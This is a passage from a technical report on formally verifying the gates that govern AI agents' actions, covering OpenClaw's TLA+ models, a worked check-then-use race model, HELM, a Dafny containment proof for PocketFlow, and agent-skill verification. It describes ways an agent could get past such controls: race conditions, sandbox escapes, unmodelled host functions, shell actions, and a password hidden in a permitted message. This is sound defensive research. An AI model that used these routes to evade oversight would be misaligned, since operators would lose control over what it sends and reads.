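McCann built four executors, which request other workflows, code evaluation, memory operations and language-model calls. The paper's abstract and conclusion give a verification time of 39–42 microseconds per executor, but the detailed results give median times of 49 and 53 microseconds for two of the four, and 11 for a minimal test module. McCann does not explain the difference, but all of these times are negligible compared with a language-model call, which takes about 800 milliseconds. The gate also keeps a record of accepted modules until the whitelist or the certifier's key changes, so most runs skip the check.

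Running an executor took 256 to 398 microseconds when the host had already compiled the module, and about 5.5 milliseconds when there was no stored compiled code. All four executors returned the expected kinds of directive, and repeated runs with the same input produced identical output.

Given these results, the design's overhead is unlikely to draw objections. The evaluation does not report any attempt to defeat the design, such as loading a module with a forbidden import or altering a certified one. Both tests would be easy to run, and they would check the gate's code, which the pen-and-paper theorems assume is correct.

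## OpenClaw: model checking governance rules in TLA+

OpenClaw's developers have used model checking on their governance rules since at least January 2026. OpenClaw is an AI assistant that was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot. Model checking needs no proof, whereas McCann's Rocq proofs took hundreds of theorems. However, it covers only the states of a finite model, while the Rocq proofs cover every program that McCann's model can represent.

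People talk to OpenClaw through chat apps, and it can run shell commands, read and write files, and send messages. Its central program, the Gateway, authenticates callers, applies the tool policy, and can send commands to nodes, which are other devices the operator has paired with it. The published claims concern the governance layer's decisions once a request has arrived, and none concerns WebAssembly.

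### What the models cover

The developers wrote the models in TLA+ and check them with TLC, its model checker. OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* names four areas: authorisation, session isolation, tool gating and safety under misconfiguration. It lists 18 checks that should pass and 17 that should fail.

| Claim | Should pass | Should fail |
|---|---:|---:|
| A password or token keeps unauthenticated callers out of a Gateway that other machines can reach | 2 | 1 |
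| A command runs on a node only if an allowlist permits it and, where the operator requires approval, someone has approved it; nobody can replay an approval | 2 | 2 |
| Requests from new contacts to pair with the assistant expire, and their number stays under a cap | 2 | 2 |
| In group chats where users must mention the assistant, an unauthorised control command cannot get round that rule | 1 | 1 |
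| Private messages from different people stay in separate sessions unless the configuration joins them | 1 | 1 |
| The cap on pairing requests holds, without duplicates, when requests overlap | 4 | 4 |
| The Gateway does not process a redelivered message twice, and all parts of a message keep one identity | 4 | 4 |
| The settings that separate or join sessions follow fixed rules of precedence | 2 | 2 |

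For the checks that should fail, vignesh07's *clawdbot-formal-models* uses deliberately buggy models, for which TLC should produce counterexamples. For example, if pairing requests are capped at three and two are pending, the faulty model can check the count for two new requests before adding either, so it accepts both and four are pending. In the correct model, a lock makes checking the count and adding a request a single step, so three are already pending when the second request is checked, and the Gateway refuses it.

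Faulty models help reveal checks that pass only because the model cannot reach a violation, for example because a typo disables the step that adds a request. If TLC finds no violation in the faulty model either, the developers know that their check could not have detected the bug in it. But the faulty models test only for bugs that somebody thought of.

OpenClaw's developers state that the models do not prove the product secure in all respects and do not verify its TypeScript code. They also state that a pass holds only within the states TLC explores, and that some claims assume correct deployment and configuration.

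However, outsiders currently cannot check the results independently. The documentation gives no bounds or state counts, so a reader cannot tell whether TLC tried two overlapping requests or ten. The models were in a separate GitHub repository, but by July 2026 OpenClaw's *Formal verification* warned that GitHub returned "Repository not found". The current version tells readers to ask the maintainers for a verified location before trying to run anything.

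OpenClaw's claim about routing also changed, though the names of its checks did not. In July, OpenClaw claimed that routing keeps private conversations in separate sessions by default. According to the current documentation, private messages share one session by default because they are all expected to come from one owner, and operators with several users have to choose a setting that separates them. The developers may have changed the product, the model or only the description. Without the specifications, nobody outside the project can tell which default TLC checked.

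### A gate in TLA+

This report uses its own model of a gate in front of the host function `send`. The model is small enough to check by hand, so the counts below come from listing its states rather than running TLC. The agent can address a message to `team`, which the operator allows, or to `stranger`, which the operator does not allow.

```
---- MODULE Gate ----
VARIABLES phase, mem, ok, sent
vars == <<phase, mem, ok, sent>>

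Args    == {"team", "stranger"}
Allowed == {"team"}

Init == /\ phase = "idle"
        /\ mem = "none"
        /\ ok = "none"
        /\ sent = "none"

Propose == /\ phase = "idle"
           /\ mem' \in Args
           /\ phase' = "proposed"
           /\ UNCHANGED <<ok, sent>>

Check == /\ phase = "proposed"
         /\ IF mem \in Allowed
              THEN phase' = "approved" /\ ok' = mem
              ELSE phase' = "denied"   /\ ok' = ok
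         /\ UNCHANGED <<mem, sent>>

Change == /\ phase \in {"proposed", "approved"}
          /\ mem' \in Args
          /\ UNCHANGED <<phase, ok, sent>>

Execute == /\ phase = "approved"
           /\ sent' = mem
           /\ phase' = "done"
           /\ UNCHANGED <<mem, ok>>

Next == Propose \/ Check \/ Change \/ Execute
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

OnlyApproved == sent # "none" => sent = ok
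====
```

The variable `phase` records how far the request has got. `mem` holds the address in the guest's memory, `ok` holds the address that the check approved, and `sent` holds the address to which the host sent the message. A prime marks a variable's value after a step. `Check`, for example, can happen only when `phase` is "proposed". If the address in `mem` is allowed, the step sets `phase` to "approved" and copies the address into `ok`. `Spec` defines a run as starting in the state that `Init` describes, with every step being one of the four actions or leaving all the variables unchanged.

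The agent performs the `Propose` and `Change` actions and may pick any address in `Args`, so the TLA+ model doesn't need to describe the language model behind the agent. *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?*, a practitioner's blog post, recommends this approach, in which the language model may return any string at any step. A result then holds whatever the language model outputs, including text that an attacker has planted.

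`OnlyApproved` is the invariant, a condition that must hold in every reachable state. If the host has sent a message, the message's address must be exactly the one the check approved. Since a refusal leaves `ok` at "none", the invariant also forbids sending after a refusal, which McCann's formula allowed.

The variables have 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 135 combinations of values, but the actions can reach only eight of them:

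| State | phase | mem | ok | sent | Next states |
|---:|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | idle | none | none | none | 2, 3 |
| 2 | proposed | team | none | none | 3, 4 |
| 3 | proposed | stranger | none | none | 2, 5 |
| 4 | approved | team | team | none | 6, 7 |
| 5 | denied | stranger | none | none | none |
| 6 | approved | stranger | team | none | 4, 8 |
| 7 | done | team | team | team | none |
| 8 | done | stranger | team | stranger | none |

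(TLC normally reports a state with no next state as a deadlock. Here it only means that the request is over, so a user would switch that report off.)

State 8 violates the invariant. TLC works outwards from the starting state, so it would report the shortest route there, through states 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8:

1. `Propose`: the agent writes `team` in its memory and calls the gate.
2. `Check`: the gate reads `team` and approves it.
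3. `Change`: another guest thread overwrites the address with `stranger`.
4. `Execute`: the host reads the memory again and sends the message to `stranger`.

This is the race between check and use that Son leaves out of scope for Governed MCP. The check ran once, before the effect, and its result was correct for the address it read.

*Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* points out that not every trace from such a model is a realistic attack. If the guest has one thread and must wait while the host function runs, `Change` cannot happen between `Check` and `Execute`, and the trace is an artefact of the model. If guest threads share memory, or the guest can keep running while the host waits for a decision, the attack is real, and an attacker can retry until the timing works. The developer can therefore judge the trace by checking whether the runtime lets guest code run between `Check`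 and `Execute`.

### Copying the arguments to the host

The repaired model adds a fifth variable, `copy`, for the host's own copy of the address, which both the check and the send now use. It starts at "none", and a new action fills it before the check:

```
Copy == /\ phase = "proposed"
        /\ copy' = mem
        /\ phase' = "copied"
        /\ UNCHANGED <<mem, ok, sent>>

Check == /\ phase = "copied"
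         /\ IF copy \in Allowed
              THEN phase' = "approved" /\ ok' = copy
              ELSE phase' = "denied"   /\ ok' = ok
         /\ UNCHANGED <<mem, copy, sent>>

Execute == /\ phase = "approved"
           /\ sent' = copy
           /\ phase' = "done"
           /\ UNCHANGED <<mem, copy, ok>>
```

`Propose` and `Change` stay as they were, except that they leave `copy` unchanged and that `Change` can now also happen in the phase "copied". The model has 13 reachable states:

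| phase | copy | mem | States |
|---|---|---|---:|
| idle | none | none | 1 |
| proposed | none | either address | 2 |
| copied | either address | either address | 4 |
| approved | team | either address | 2 |
| denied | stranger | either address | 2 |
| done | team | either address | 2 |

A message has left only in the last two states, where `ok` and `sent` are both `team`, so the invariant holds. The agent can still overwrite `mem` after the check, but the host no longer reads it.

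A gate that refused every request would also satisfy `OnlyApproved`. To rule this out, the developer can have TLC check the false claim that `sent` is always "none". TLC should reject the claim and print a run in which `team` receives a message. The developer can also keep the original model in the test suite as the faulty counterpart of the repaired one, the way OpenClaw pairs its models.

### Approvals in OpenClaw

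OpenClaw has the same problem over a longer interval, because a person may take minutes to approve a command. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a repair much like `copy`. For a command on a node, OpenClaw prepares one plan with the exact command, folder and session, and stores it with the approval request. After approval, the Gateway forwards the stored plan. If the caller has changed the command in the meantime, the Gateway rejects the run.

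Real commands are harder to specify exactly than the two addresses in the gate model. The command `python3 report.py` can stay the same while someone rewrites `report.py`. According to the current edition of *Exec approvals*, OpenClaw therefore extends the approval to one script file and denies the run if that file changes before execution. Shortly before launch, it also checks that a program's name still refers to the same program. *Exec approvals* calls the file check best-effort because an interpreter can load code in ways that OpenClaw does not model. If OpenClaw cannot identify exactly one file to tie to the approval, it refuses to create an approval for that run.

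In a March 2026 security advisory, OpenClaw (2026) disclosed that in an earlier version a caller could reuse an approved request with different environment variables, which are settings passed to a program at startup that can change what it does. The flaw required an uncommon setup, and the advisory database rates its severity as low. In the fixed version, an approval covers the command, folder, agent, session and environment, and OpenClaw refuses any request that does not match.

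The flaw was in approvals for commands on nodes, one of the areas the models cover. Moltbot's *Formal Verification (Security Models)* had claimed in January that approvals carry tokens that prevent replay "in the model". That claim can be true while the flaw goes undetected, because TLC can find a changed environment only if the model has a variable for it.

Many installations do not use approvals, because OpenClaw by default runs commands on the Gateway's machine and on nodes without asking anyone. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes this as intentional for a single trusted operator. The modelled claim remains true under this default because it requires a live approval only "when configured".

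### Isolation as an assumption

The repaired gate is safe because none of the agent's actions writes to `copy`. That restriction is the sandbox, and the person who writes the model puts it there. TLC cannot test it against a real runtime. One more action would represent a guest that has escaped:

```
Escape == /\ phase = "approved"
          /\ copy' \in Args
          /\ UNCHANGED <<phase, mem, ok, sent>>
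```

If the model included `Escape` among the possible steps, TLC would find a run in which the check approves `team`, the guest overwrites the host's copy, and the host sends the message to `stranger`. A guest that exploited either of the critical Wasmtime errors of April 2026 could have tampered in a similar way with a governance layer in the same process. Whether the gate passes depends on whether the modeller includes `Escape`. To justify leaving it out, the modeller needs evidence from outside the model, such as Iris-Wasm's theorem about the language together with vWasm's theorem about the machine code.

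The policy's protection is also an assumption, because `Allowed` is a constant that no action in the model can change. To examine a policy that changes while the agent runs, the modeller would have to make `Allowed` a variable and list every action that may write to it. That list would also be a claim about the real system.

A host function that the modeller forgets does not appear in the results at all. The small module in the first section also imported `log`. The gate model has no action for it, so the repaired gate would pass even if `log` forwarded everything to an outside monitoring service. The missing action is short:

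```
Log == /\ phase # "idle"
       /\ sent' = mem
       /\ UNCHANGED <<phase, mem, copy, ok>>
```

Now `Propose` followed by `Log` violates the invariant, because something has left the host while `ok` is still "none". But a developer who remembers to write this action has already noticed that `log` needs a check. A model that covered only Anima OS's host functions would have passed, despite the six system calls that reach a resource without a check.

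OpenClaw's session tools are a real example of a second route. The models' claims about sessions concern which session a message enters. But according to the *Security trust model*, an agent that runs outside the sandbox can by default list, read and search every other agent's sessions on the same Gateway, including other users' transcripts, so even perfect routing would not keep those transcripts secret. OpenClaw does not count this as a vulnerability, because it supports only one trust boundary per Gateway, meaning one operator or a team whose members trust each other. Operators with mutually hostile users need separate Gateways.

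Several agents together can also leak data without breaking any individual rule. In an example from *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?*, one agent retrieves personal data and passes it to another that can post in a public channel. The post suggests recording agents, tools, permissions and data flows as facts, then searching them repeatedly for a path from an untrusted source to a highly privileged tool. These facts are easier to keep up to date than a TLA+ model, but neither approach can find a path through a tool that nobody included.

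### How many values are enough

TLC explores the gate for two addresses, while a real agent can choose among a vast number. With n addresses, one of them allowed, the repaired model has 2n² + 2n + 1 reachable states, which is 13 for two addresses, 221 for ten and about two million for a thousand. If the model included all possible ten-byte addresses, it would have more than 10⁴⁸ reachable states, too many for any computer to list.

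Small bounds can hide faults. Suppose a developer keeps the original gate, without the copy, and tries to repair it by testing the address again at the moment of sending:

```
Execute == /\ phase = "approved"
           /\ mem \in Allowed
           /\ sent' = mem
           /\ phase' = "done"
           /\ UNCHANGED <<mem, ok>>
```

With `team` and `stranger` as the only addresses, the invariant holds, because the second test stops `stranger`, leaving only `team`. The fault appears when a third address, `archive`, is added and also allowed. The agent can then obtain approval for `team`, change the address to `archive` and pass the second test, so the host sends the message to an address that this approval did not cover. That would be a bypass if a person had approved this one message to `team`.

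The number of requests is also bounded. Each run of the gate model handles only one, so the model cannot show an agent using one approval twice. The pairing race needs at least two overlapping requests and a cap low enough for TLC to reach. Testers often find that small cases are enough to expose a bug, but this needs a separate argument for each model.

For the repaired gate, a short argument removes the limit on addresses. Three facts hold at the start, and every action preserves them:

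- Until `phase` is "done", `sent` is "none".
- While `phase` is "approved", `copy` equals `ok`.
- If `sent` is not "none", it equals `ok`.

`Execute`, for example, sets `sent` to `copy`, which equals `ok` by the second fact. Only `Check` changes `ok`, and it happens before anything has been sent. This reasoning doesn't depend on how many addresses `Args` contains, so the invariant holds for any set of addresses. The third fact is `OnlyApproved` itself. The other two are needed because `OnlyApproved` alone is too weak to prove that each step preserves it.

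### Mindburn Labs' fail-closed model

Unlike OpenClaw, Mindburn Labs reports the size of its search. Its working paper *HELM*, published on 29 April 2026, covers a TLA+ model of the company's own product, so the results are the developer's own account. *HELM* describes the product as a firewall that checks an agent's tool calls before execution. The firewall is meant to fail closed, which means it refuses a call if a check hits an error.

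In the model, each of six gates (freeze, context, identity, egress, threat and delegation) has passed, denied, failed with an error or not yet answered. The overall verdict is pending, allow or deny. A flag records whether an organisation-wide freeze is active, and a counter limits each run to three actions. The company checked four invariants:

1. If any gate has failed with an error, the verdict is not "allow".
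2. If any gate has not answered, the verdict is not "allow".
3. If the verdict is "allow", every gate has passed.
4. During a freeze, the verdict is not "allow".

The company reports that TLC generated 171,825 states, of which 32,775 were distinct, and found no violation. If the counter runs from 0 to 3 and the model has no other variables, there are 4⁶ × 3 × 2 × 4 = 98,304 possible combinations of values, so the run reached about a third of them.

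The third of the four invariants implies the first two, because a gate that has failed or has not responded has not passed. Separate names may still help developers, since a violation of the first invariant points directly to error handling.

The model's larger limit is that its invariants concern only the verdict. As described, it has no variable for a tool's arguments or for whether the tool ran. All four invariants would still hold if a component ran a tool after receiving "deny", or ran it with arguments other than those approved. `OnlyApproved` covers both cases because the gate model records what the host sent.

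The fourth invariant also depends on a simplification. To satisfy it, a freeze has to cancel an existing "allow" in the same step, or wait until no "allow" is in force. In a running system, the approved call may already have been sent to the tool when someone orders the freeze. The company says the model leaves out timing and concurrency and does not establish that the product's Go code is correct.

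### From the model to the code

The simplest way to tie a model to a program is to take part of the model from the source code. A script in vignesh07's repository extracted the names and groups of OpenClaw's tools from the file that defines the tool policy, and some checks compared the model with them. A planned job would have repeated the extraction automatically and failed if the model no longer matched the code. This can catch a new tool that is missing from the model, but not a code change that moves a policy check after the effect. OpenClaw's main repository still runs none of the models automatically.

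Other projects start from the model or run their checks more often. *ClawLess* (2026) describes a system in which a solver validates a formal security policy and a compiler then translates it into settings for the sandbox and the runtime monitor. Nobody has to copy the policy by hand, but users have to trust the compiler and the mechanisms that apply the settings. GaugeWright, describing its own product in *Verifying the security claims*, says that each of the product's strongest claims has a model in Quint, a specification language related to TLA+, and a test that tries to break the claim. The company also says that automatic checks enforce them on every change.

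Test generation turns paths through a model into tests of the real program. The counterexample from the first gate model would become a test that pauses the host after the check, overwrites the address in the guest's memory and lets the host continue. The repaired code should send the message to `team`. The test needs to control timing, because at full speed it might never overwrite the address between the check and the use. McCann's comparison of the runtime with a reference program also tests code against a model, but with random inputs.

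Trace checking works in the opposite direction. The real program logs its steps, and a tool checks whether the model permits that sequence. A log showing a check of `team` followed by a message to `stranger` would match no run of the repaired gate. Trace checking can examine long runs of the deployed system, including its timing. But it covers only the runs that occurred and the functions that write to the log, so it would still miss a host function that was left out of both the model and the logging.

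A refinement proof, such as the Dafny proof in the next section, applies to every run. For the gate, the prover would first define which values in the program's memory correspond to `phase`, `copy` and the other variables, then try to match the code's steps to the model's. This would expose a flaw in the repaired model. The action `Copy` sets `copy` to the current value of `mem` in one step, but real code copies an address byte by byte. If the guest overwrites the address halfway through, the host's copy can contain the start of one address and the end of another, a value that `mem` never held. `Copy` does not permit this, so the proof would fail at that step.

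The remedy is to leave the code as it is and weaken the model by letting `Copy` store any address, including mixtures. The three facts still hold because none of them involves `mem`. The check applies to whichever address `Copy` stored, and the host either sends the message to that address or doesn't send it.

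## Containment verification: proving an agent framework for every possible action

The refinement proof that would connect the gate model to real code was only a sketch. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) carry out such a proof for an agent framework, the software that receives and performs each action a language model chooses. Their proof covers every action the framework can receive, with paths and tool names of any length. The verifier for Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, checks each step.

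Moon and Varshney verify the dispatch loop of PocketFlow, a Python framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow program, called a Flow, is a graph whose nodes are pieces of Python code and whose edges are labeled with action names. The loop runs a node, takes the action it produces and follows the matching edge to the next node. Larger frameworks such as LangChain also have some form of this loop.

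### An AI that may return anything

Where the framework would query a language model, the Dafny program calls a procedure that may return any value of the type `Action`. Moon and Varshney call it a havoc oracle, after a command in verification languages that gives a variable an arbitrary value. The proof contains no description of a language model, so its result holds whatever a real model returns, as in the gate model, where the agent could pick any address.

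The type still limits what the AI can request. An action takes one of four forms, including a request to read a path and a request to call a tool. The path may be any string, but if none of the forms represents opening a network connection, the AI cannot request one.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that write programs. Its oracle is an arbitrary function that takes a prompt and returns a program of a required type. That program may call further agents, up to a fixed depth. Because the oracle is a function, it always returns the same output for the same inputs. The havoc oracle can return a different output each time, so it also covers an agent that responds differently when given the same prompt again.

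### Two transition systems and three conditions

The proof compares two transition systems. P describes what the dispatch loop does, and S is a specification of what it may do. Each has starting states and steps, and every step emits an event e:

v —e→ v′

The event is either an effect, such as reading a particular path, or a stutter, which represents a rejected action or an early return. In PocketFlow, the state v records the paths read so far, the tools called and the number of steps taken.

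A policy determines which events may occur. PocketFlow's policy permits

- a read only if the path is under the workspace root, a folder that the operator chooses,
- a tool call only if the tool is on an allowlist, and
- a further step only while the count is below a limit.

P and S each have their own version of the policy, Π_P and Π_S. To connect the systems, the prover defines a function α that translates states of P into states of S, and a function β that does the same for events. Slightly simplified, Moon and Varshney require three conditions:

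1. Start: if v is a starting state of P, then α(v) is a starting state of S.
2. Step: if P can take the step v —e→ v′, then S can take the step α(v) —β(e)→ α(v′).
3. Policy: if β(e) obeys Π_S, then e obeys Π_P.

The soundness theorem adds one more premise, that S emits only events that obey Π_S, whatever actions the AI returns. Together, the premises imply that every event in every run of P obeys Π_P.

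The proof is by induction on the steps of the run. By the first condition, S can start in α(v₀) when P starts in v₀. Suppose P has reached v and S has reached α(v). The AI returns some action, and P responds with the step v —e→ v′. By the second condition, S can respond to the same action with the event β(e) and move to α(v′). Since S emits only permitted events, β(e) obeys Π_S, so by the third condition e obeys Π_P. P is now in v′ and S in α(v′), so the same argument applies to the next step.

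The second condition may fail in states that P can never reach, so the Dafny proof uses an invariant, as the proof about the repaired gate did. Among other things, the invariant requires the step count to stay within the limit and the recorded history to have the length that the step count implies. Dafny checks that the invariant holds at the start and that every step preserves it.

### A read outside the workspace

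Suppose the workspace root is `work`. The agent has already read `work/notes`, and the AI now returns a request to read `keys/admin`.

1. A small piece of Python code passes the action to the verified loop.
2. The loop tests whether `keys/admin` is under `work`, and the test fails.
3. The loop emits a stutter. It opens no file, and the list of paths read still contains only `work/notes`.

In the proof, this stutter in P matches a stutter in S, which obeys the policy because nothing happens outside the framework. If a developer had left out the test, P could also emit a read of `keys/admin`. S has no matching step, so the second condition would fail and Dafny would reject the proof.

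The final lemma in the Dafny code expresses the rule about reads as a condition on every recorded path:

StartsWith(path, workspace_root)

If `StartsWith` compares text, as its name suggests, this condition is too weak. The path `work/../keys/admin` starts with `work`, but the operating system would open `keys/admin`. The path `workers/payroll` also starts with `work` but is in a different folder. WaVe's policy rules out the first path by tracking how deep each part of a path goes. Dafny, like Prusti, cannot detect a weakness in the condition itself. An operator would have to resolve each path before applying `StartsWith` or check that some other part of the system does so.

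The tool rule is also coarse because it checks the tool's name against the allowlist but does not restrict the arguments. If `send` is on the list, the agent may message a stranger as well as `team-inbox`. The method allows policies about arguments, so a developer could add a rule about destinations and prove it the same way.

### From Dafny to Python

Dafny translates the verified program into Python, where the havoc oracle becomes a call to a function the operator supplies, normally one that queries a language model. The result is a new version of PocketFlow's loop. Developers who install the ordinary framework still get the original, which Dafny has not checked.

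Moon and Varshney limit their theorem to the transition system P and do not claim to have verified the running Python. Their trusted base includes the policy, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and the Python code that turns a model's text into actions. They also list the translations α and β as trusted, although the final lemma is directly about the paths and tools that P records. A wrong translation could therefore make the proof fail but could not make that lemma false.

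The code that produces actions can contain some errors without weakening the guarantee. If it turns a request for one file into a request for another, the loop still checks the resulting request like any other action. But if this code used Python's `eval`, which executes text as a program, the AI could cause an effect before the loop received any action.

The compiled program recorded only permitted events when tested with both permitted and forbidden actions. This is useful evidence about the translation into Python, but P does not represent concurrency, so neither the theorem nor these tests rule out races between threads.

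*Stop Means Stop* uses tests to connect its proofs to the code of a gate written in Rust. The gate must never, for example, release a rejected effect or release the same effect twice. Verus, a verifier for Rust, proves these properties for a model that mirrors the gate's code line by line, and tests compare the model with the code. Another tool, Loom, tests the actual code under different thread orderings. Comparison tests are a weaker link than compiling the verified program itself, but the study provides evidence about concurrency that the PocketFlow proof lacks. Its increasingly strict checks also exposed two defects that ordinary tests had missed.

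### Specifications written by language models

Moon and Varshney used language models to write the specifications and proofs, which is normally slow work for experts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped explore the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and repaired failed proofs. The seven-phase pipeline maps the Flow's graph, describes the types its nodes use, and writes a specification and proof for each path the loop can take between nodes. It then validates them, runs Dafny, classifies any failure and repairs the proof.

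Dafny catches mistakes in a proof, whoever wrote it, but it doesn't check whether the specification is worth proving. A language model that reads the code might write a specification that only restates what the code does, which the code would trivially satisfy. To prevent this, the pipeline has the model derive the safety property from the interface description and a fixed template, without access to the implementation. A later phase can read the implementation but cannot weaken the property.

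Moon and Varshney state this separation in information-theoretic terms, saying that given the interface description and the language model's weights, the property contains no further information about the implementation. This is true but weaker than it sounds, because a language model with access to the repository wrote the interface description. PocketFlow's code has also been public since 2024, so Opus 4.7 may have been trained on it.

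Each specification then has to pass three gates:

| Gate | What it does | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Dafny parses the code and checks its types within 30 seconds. | Success |
| Vacuity | The pipeline strips the invariant to a minimum and empties the proofs of the lemmas. | Verification fails |
| Discrimination | A language model inserts a plausible error into the proof file. | Verification fails |

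The last two gates reject specifications that Dafny would accept even with a missing or faulty proof.

The team tried the pipeline on two Flows, an agent that reads files and one that looks up documents before answering a question. They ran it on each Flow with and without access to the implementation during the property phase, for four runs in total. Every path passed all three gates, and Dafny completed the proofs in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path, which is fast enough to repeat them after a change to the code. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the units of text that language models process. Two small Flows are little evidence of how the pipeline would handle a large framework.

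### A condition about an empty list

One of the four successful runs produced a safety condition with no content. In the document Flow, the node `ReadDocNode` adds each document it reads to the list `docs_read`, and the allowlist `allowed_docs` limits what it may read. The fixed template has neither field. Its closest equivalents are `tool_calls` and `allowed_tools`.

When Opus 4.7 had no access to the implementation, it treated reading a document as a kind of tool call. The specification required each new entry in `tool_calls` to be on the allowlist, so it expressed the right rule under different names. With access to the implementation, the model recognised that `docs_read` was a separate field and left `tool_calls` unchanged at every node. The safety condition was still:

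for every j with 0 ≤ j < |tool_calls|: tool_calls[j] is in allowed_tools

The list was always empty, so no such j existed and the condition was vacuously true of every run. Suppose only `handbook` is on the document allowlist, and a mistake in the node lets the agent read `salaries`. The list `tool_calls` is still empty, so the condition still holds. Dafny would have accepted the condition even if `ReadDocNode` had no allowlist check at all.

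The gates did not detect this because they test other parts of the proof. The resolution gate checks only that the code is well formed. In the vacuity gate, verification fails because facts about things like step counts and history no longer have a proof. An inserted error can make verification fail in the discrimination gate for the same reason. Each failure counts as a pass for the specification, although neither involves `tool_calls`.

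Moon and Varshney propose a further check, called template fitness, which would confirm for every safety condition that some reachable state has an entry in the relevant field. The document Flow would fail this check because no run adds anything to `tool_calls`. Having TLC check the false claim that the repaired gate never sends a message applies the same idea.

Template fitness would catch this case but not every similar one. If a Flow called one ordinary tool and also read documents, `tool_calls` would have an entry and the check would pass, even if no condition covered the documents. A stricter test would delete the allowlist check from `ReadDocNode`'s source code, regenerate the model and require verification to fail. The existing gates cannot do this because they change only the proof file.

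*Bounded Loops* (2026) reports another vacuous guarantee, this time in shipped software for running agents. A theorem established the integrity of a hash chain in the software's log, but the component that wrote the log never produced the chain. The theorem remained "correct and vacuous" across four releases. Looking for a non-empty chain in the model would not have revealed the problem, because the chain was missing from the code. A test of the real program would have revealed it, for example by altering a log entry and checking whether the software noticed.

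### Independence from capability

According to Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' announcement of the talk *Containment Verification*, the proof applies whether the AI system is narrow, superintelligent, aligned or adversarial. This is correct as a description of the theorem, because the induction uses only an action's type, and even a superintelligent system can return only values of that type. The abstract of *Containment Verification* restricts the claim to "the modeled typed action boundary", and much depends on that restriction in a real deployment.

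The guarantee covers a deployed agent only if every external effect available to the agent passes through the verified loop. Moon and Varshney call this condition effect exclusivity, and it corresponds to the premise that the agent has no other route. Their theorem does not cover direct Python calls, libraries in other languages, unrestricted access to files or the network, or bugs in the runtime and the operating system. They recommend adding a sandbox and reviewing the code that supplies the actions. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (2026) states a similar limit: its method applies to registered actions and does not discover omitted effects.

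Python does little to establish effect exclusivity. As with the in-process guardrails described earlier, the premise fails if the agent runs its own code in the same process. If the AI returns only text, a careful review of the developer's nodes may be enough to establish the premise. A WebAssembly guest whose only import passes actions to the verified loop could also satisfy it, but a runtime bug like those fixed in Wasmtime in April 2026 could let the guest bypass the loop.

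Moon and Varshney argue that their assumption has an advantage over assumptions about a model's behaviour because it concerns ordinary code, so it does not become less true as AI systems improve. They are right that an agent's abilities do not determine whether another route exists, but those abilities do affect whether the agent finds it. Language models have already found sandbox escapes in Wasmtime. An error that a weak agent would never discover may be easy for a stronger one to exploit, even though the theorem is unaffected.

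A more capable agent can also do more with the actions it is allowed to take. For example, it might take a password from `work/notes` and hide it in a harmless-looking message to a permitted destination. The method does not cover deception or manipulation, because judging them requires interpreting the AI's output.

### Why a shell action empties the guarantee

If a developer adds an action `Shell(command)`, which runs any command on the machine, the proof can still succeed. But the event then contains only the command's text, so the policy has the same problem as Son's gateway and OpenClaw's approvals. For example, `python3 work/tidy.py` does not show what the script will do, and the agent may have written the script itself.

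A policy must permit some commands for the shell action to be useful, but permitting all of them guarantees nothing about files or messages. As with McCann's executors on BEAM, no algorithm can judge every command correctly. The developer could allow a short list of exact commands with known effects, but that would effectively replace the shell with a few narrow actions.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) encounters this problem in defining what an agent could eventually reach. It treats that set as impossible to compute once the agent's behaviour includes shell commands, and instead guarantees a ceiling that the operator sets when granting authority. A sandbox around the shell could enforce such a ceiling for shell actions, but the guarantee would then come from the sandbox rather than the proof about the loop.

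The PocketFlow policy has this problem even without a new action. If an operator puts a tool named `shell` on the allowlist, every call to it obeys the policy, whatever the command does. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that with a generic shell, the guarantee is only as strong as the shell's own restrictions, and they recommend that framework developers offer narrow actions instead. They have not yet tried the method on a framework with dozens of action types.

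Narrow tools can also do more than they declare. *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (2026) presents a monitor that compares a tool's output with the effects the tool was supposed to have, and keeps undeclared effects out of the state that later decisions depend on. But the monitor acts after the tool has run, so it cannot recall an email the tool has already sent. PocketFlow's loop decides whether to allow a call before it runs, but its policy does not describe what happens inside the tool.

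### Metere's methods for agent skills

Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, also assumes that a language model may request anything, but studies agent skills. A skill is a package of written instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Its manifest declares a set D of capabilities, such as reading files or accessing the network. Metere aims to prove that neither the scripts nor the model's requests can cause an effect outside D.

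The earlier *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) introduced four levels of assurance, from UNVERIFIED through DECLARED and TESTED to FORMAL. At FORMAL, the runtime no longer asks a person to approve irreversible actions within the declared capabilities. The evidence for that level therefore has to be strong enough to replace human approval. Metere proposes three methods and has implemented simpler versions of them in an open-source framework, enclawed:

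| Method | Proposed | Implemented |
|---|---|---|
| A: analyse the scripts | Abstract interpretation, which follows a program on summaries of its possible values to find every effect it could have | Scanners that search Python, shell and JavaScript or TypeScript code for known patterns |
| B: restrict the model's requests | A type system that rejects runtime code able to pass on an undeclared request | A function that raises an error when an undeclared request arrives |
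| C: search for unlogged changes | An SMT solver that examines sessions of up to 100 requests | A program that enumerates every sequence of capabilities up to a chosen length |

The implementation passes all of its 53 tests, and Metere states that it needs no SMT solver, refinement-type checker or external analysis engine. But the worked example includes results from the code-analysis tool Semgrep and the solver Z3, which don't come with the default version.

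The theorem for method A requires an analyser that never misses an effect. The implemented scanners assume that a script using `eval` could do anything, but a pattern search can still miss a function whose name the script builds as it runs, much like the searches that failed on McCann's BEAM platform.

Method B's runtime error stops an undeclared request that reaches the check, but it does not prove that every request reaches the check. The proposed type system would force developers to put a test before each dispatch, but the program would still have to run that test when a request arrives, because the compiler cannot inspect requests that a model has not yet made. Metere also relies on a separate inspection to show that no other code calls the host directly.

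Metere makes a related claim that a hostile model can leak at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits per request, which is two bits for a skill with three capabilities. This limit counts only which capability the model chooses, but a permitted web request also contains an address, which can hold an entire password.

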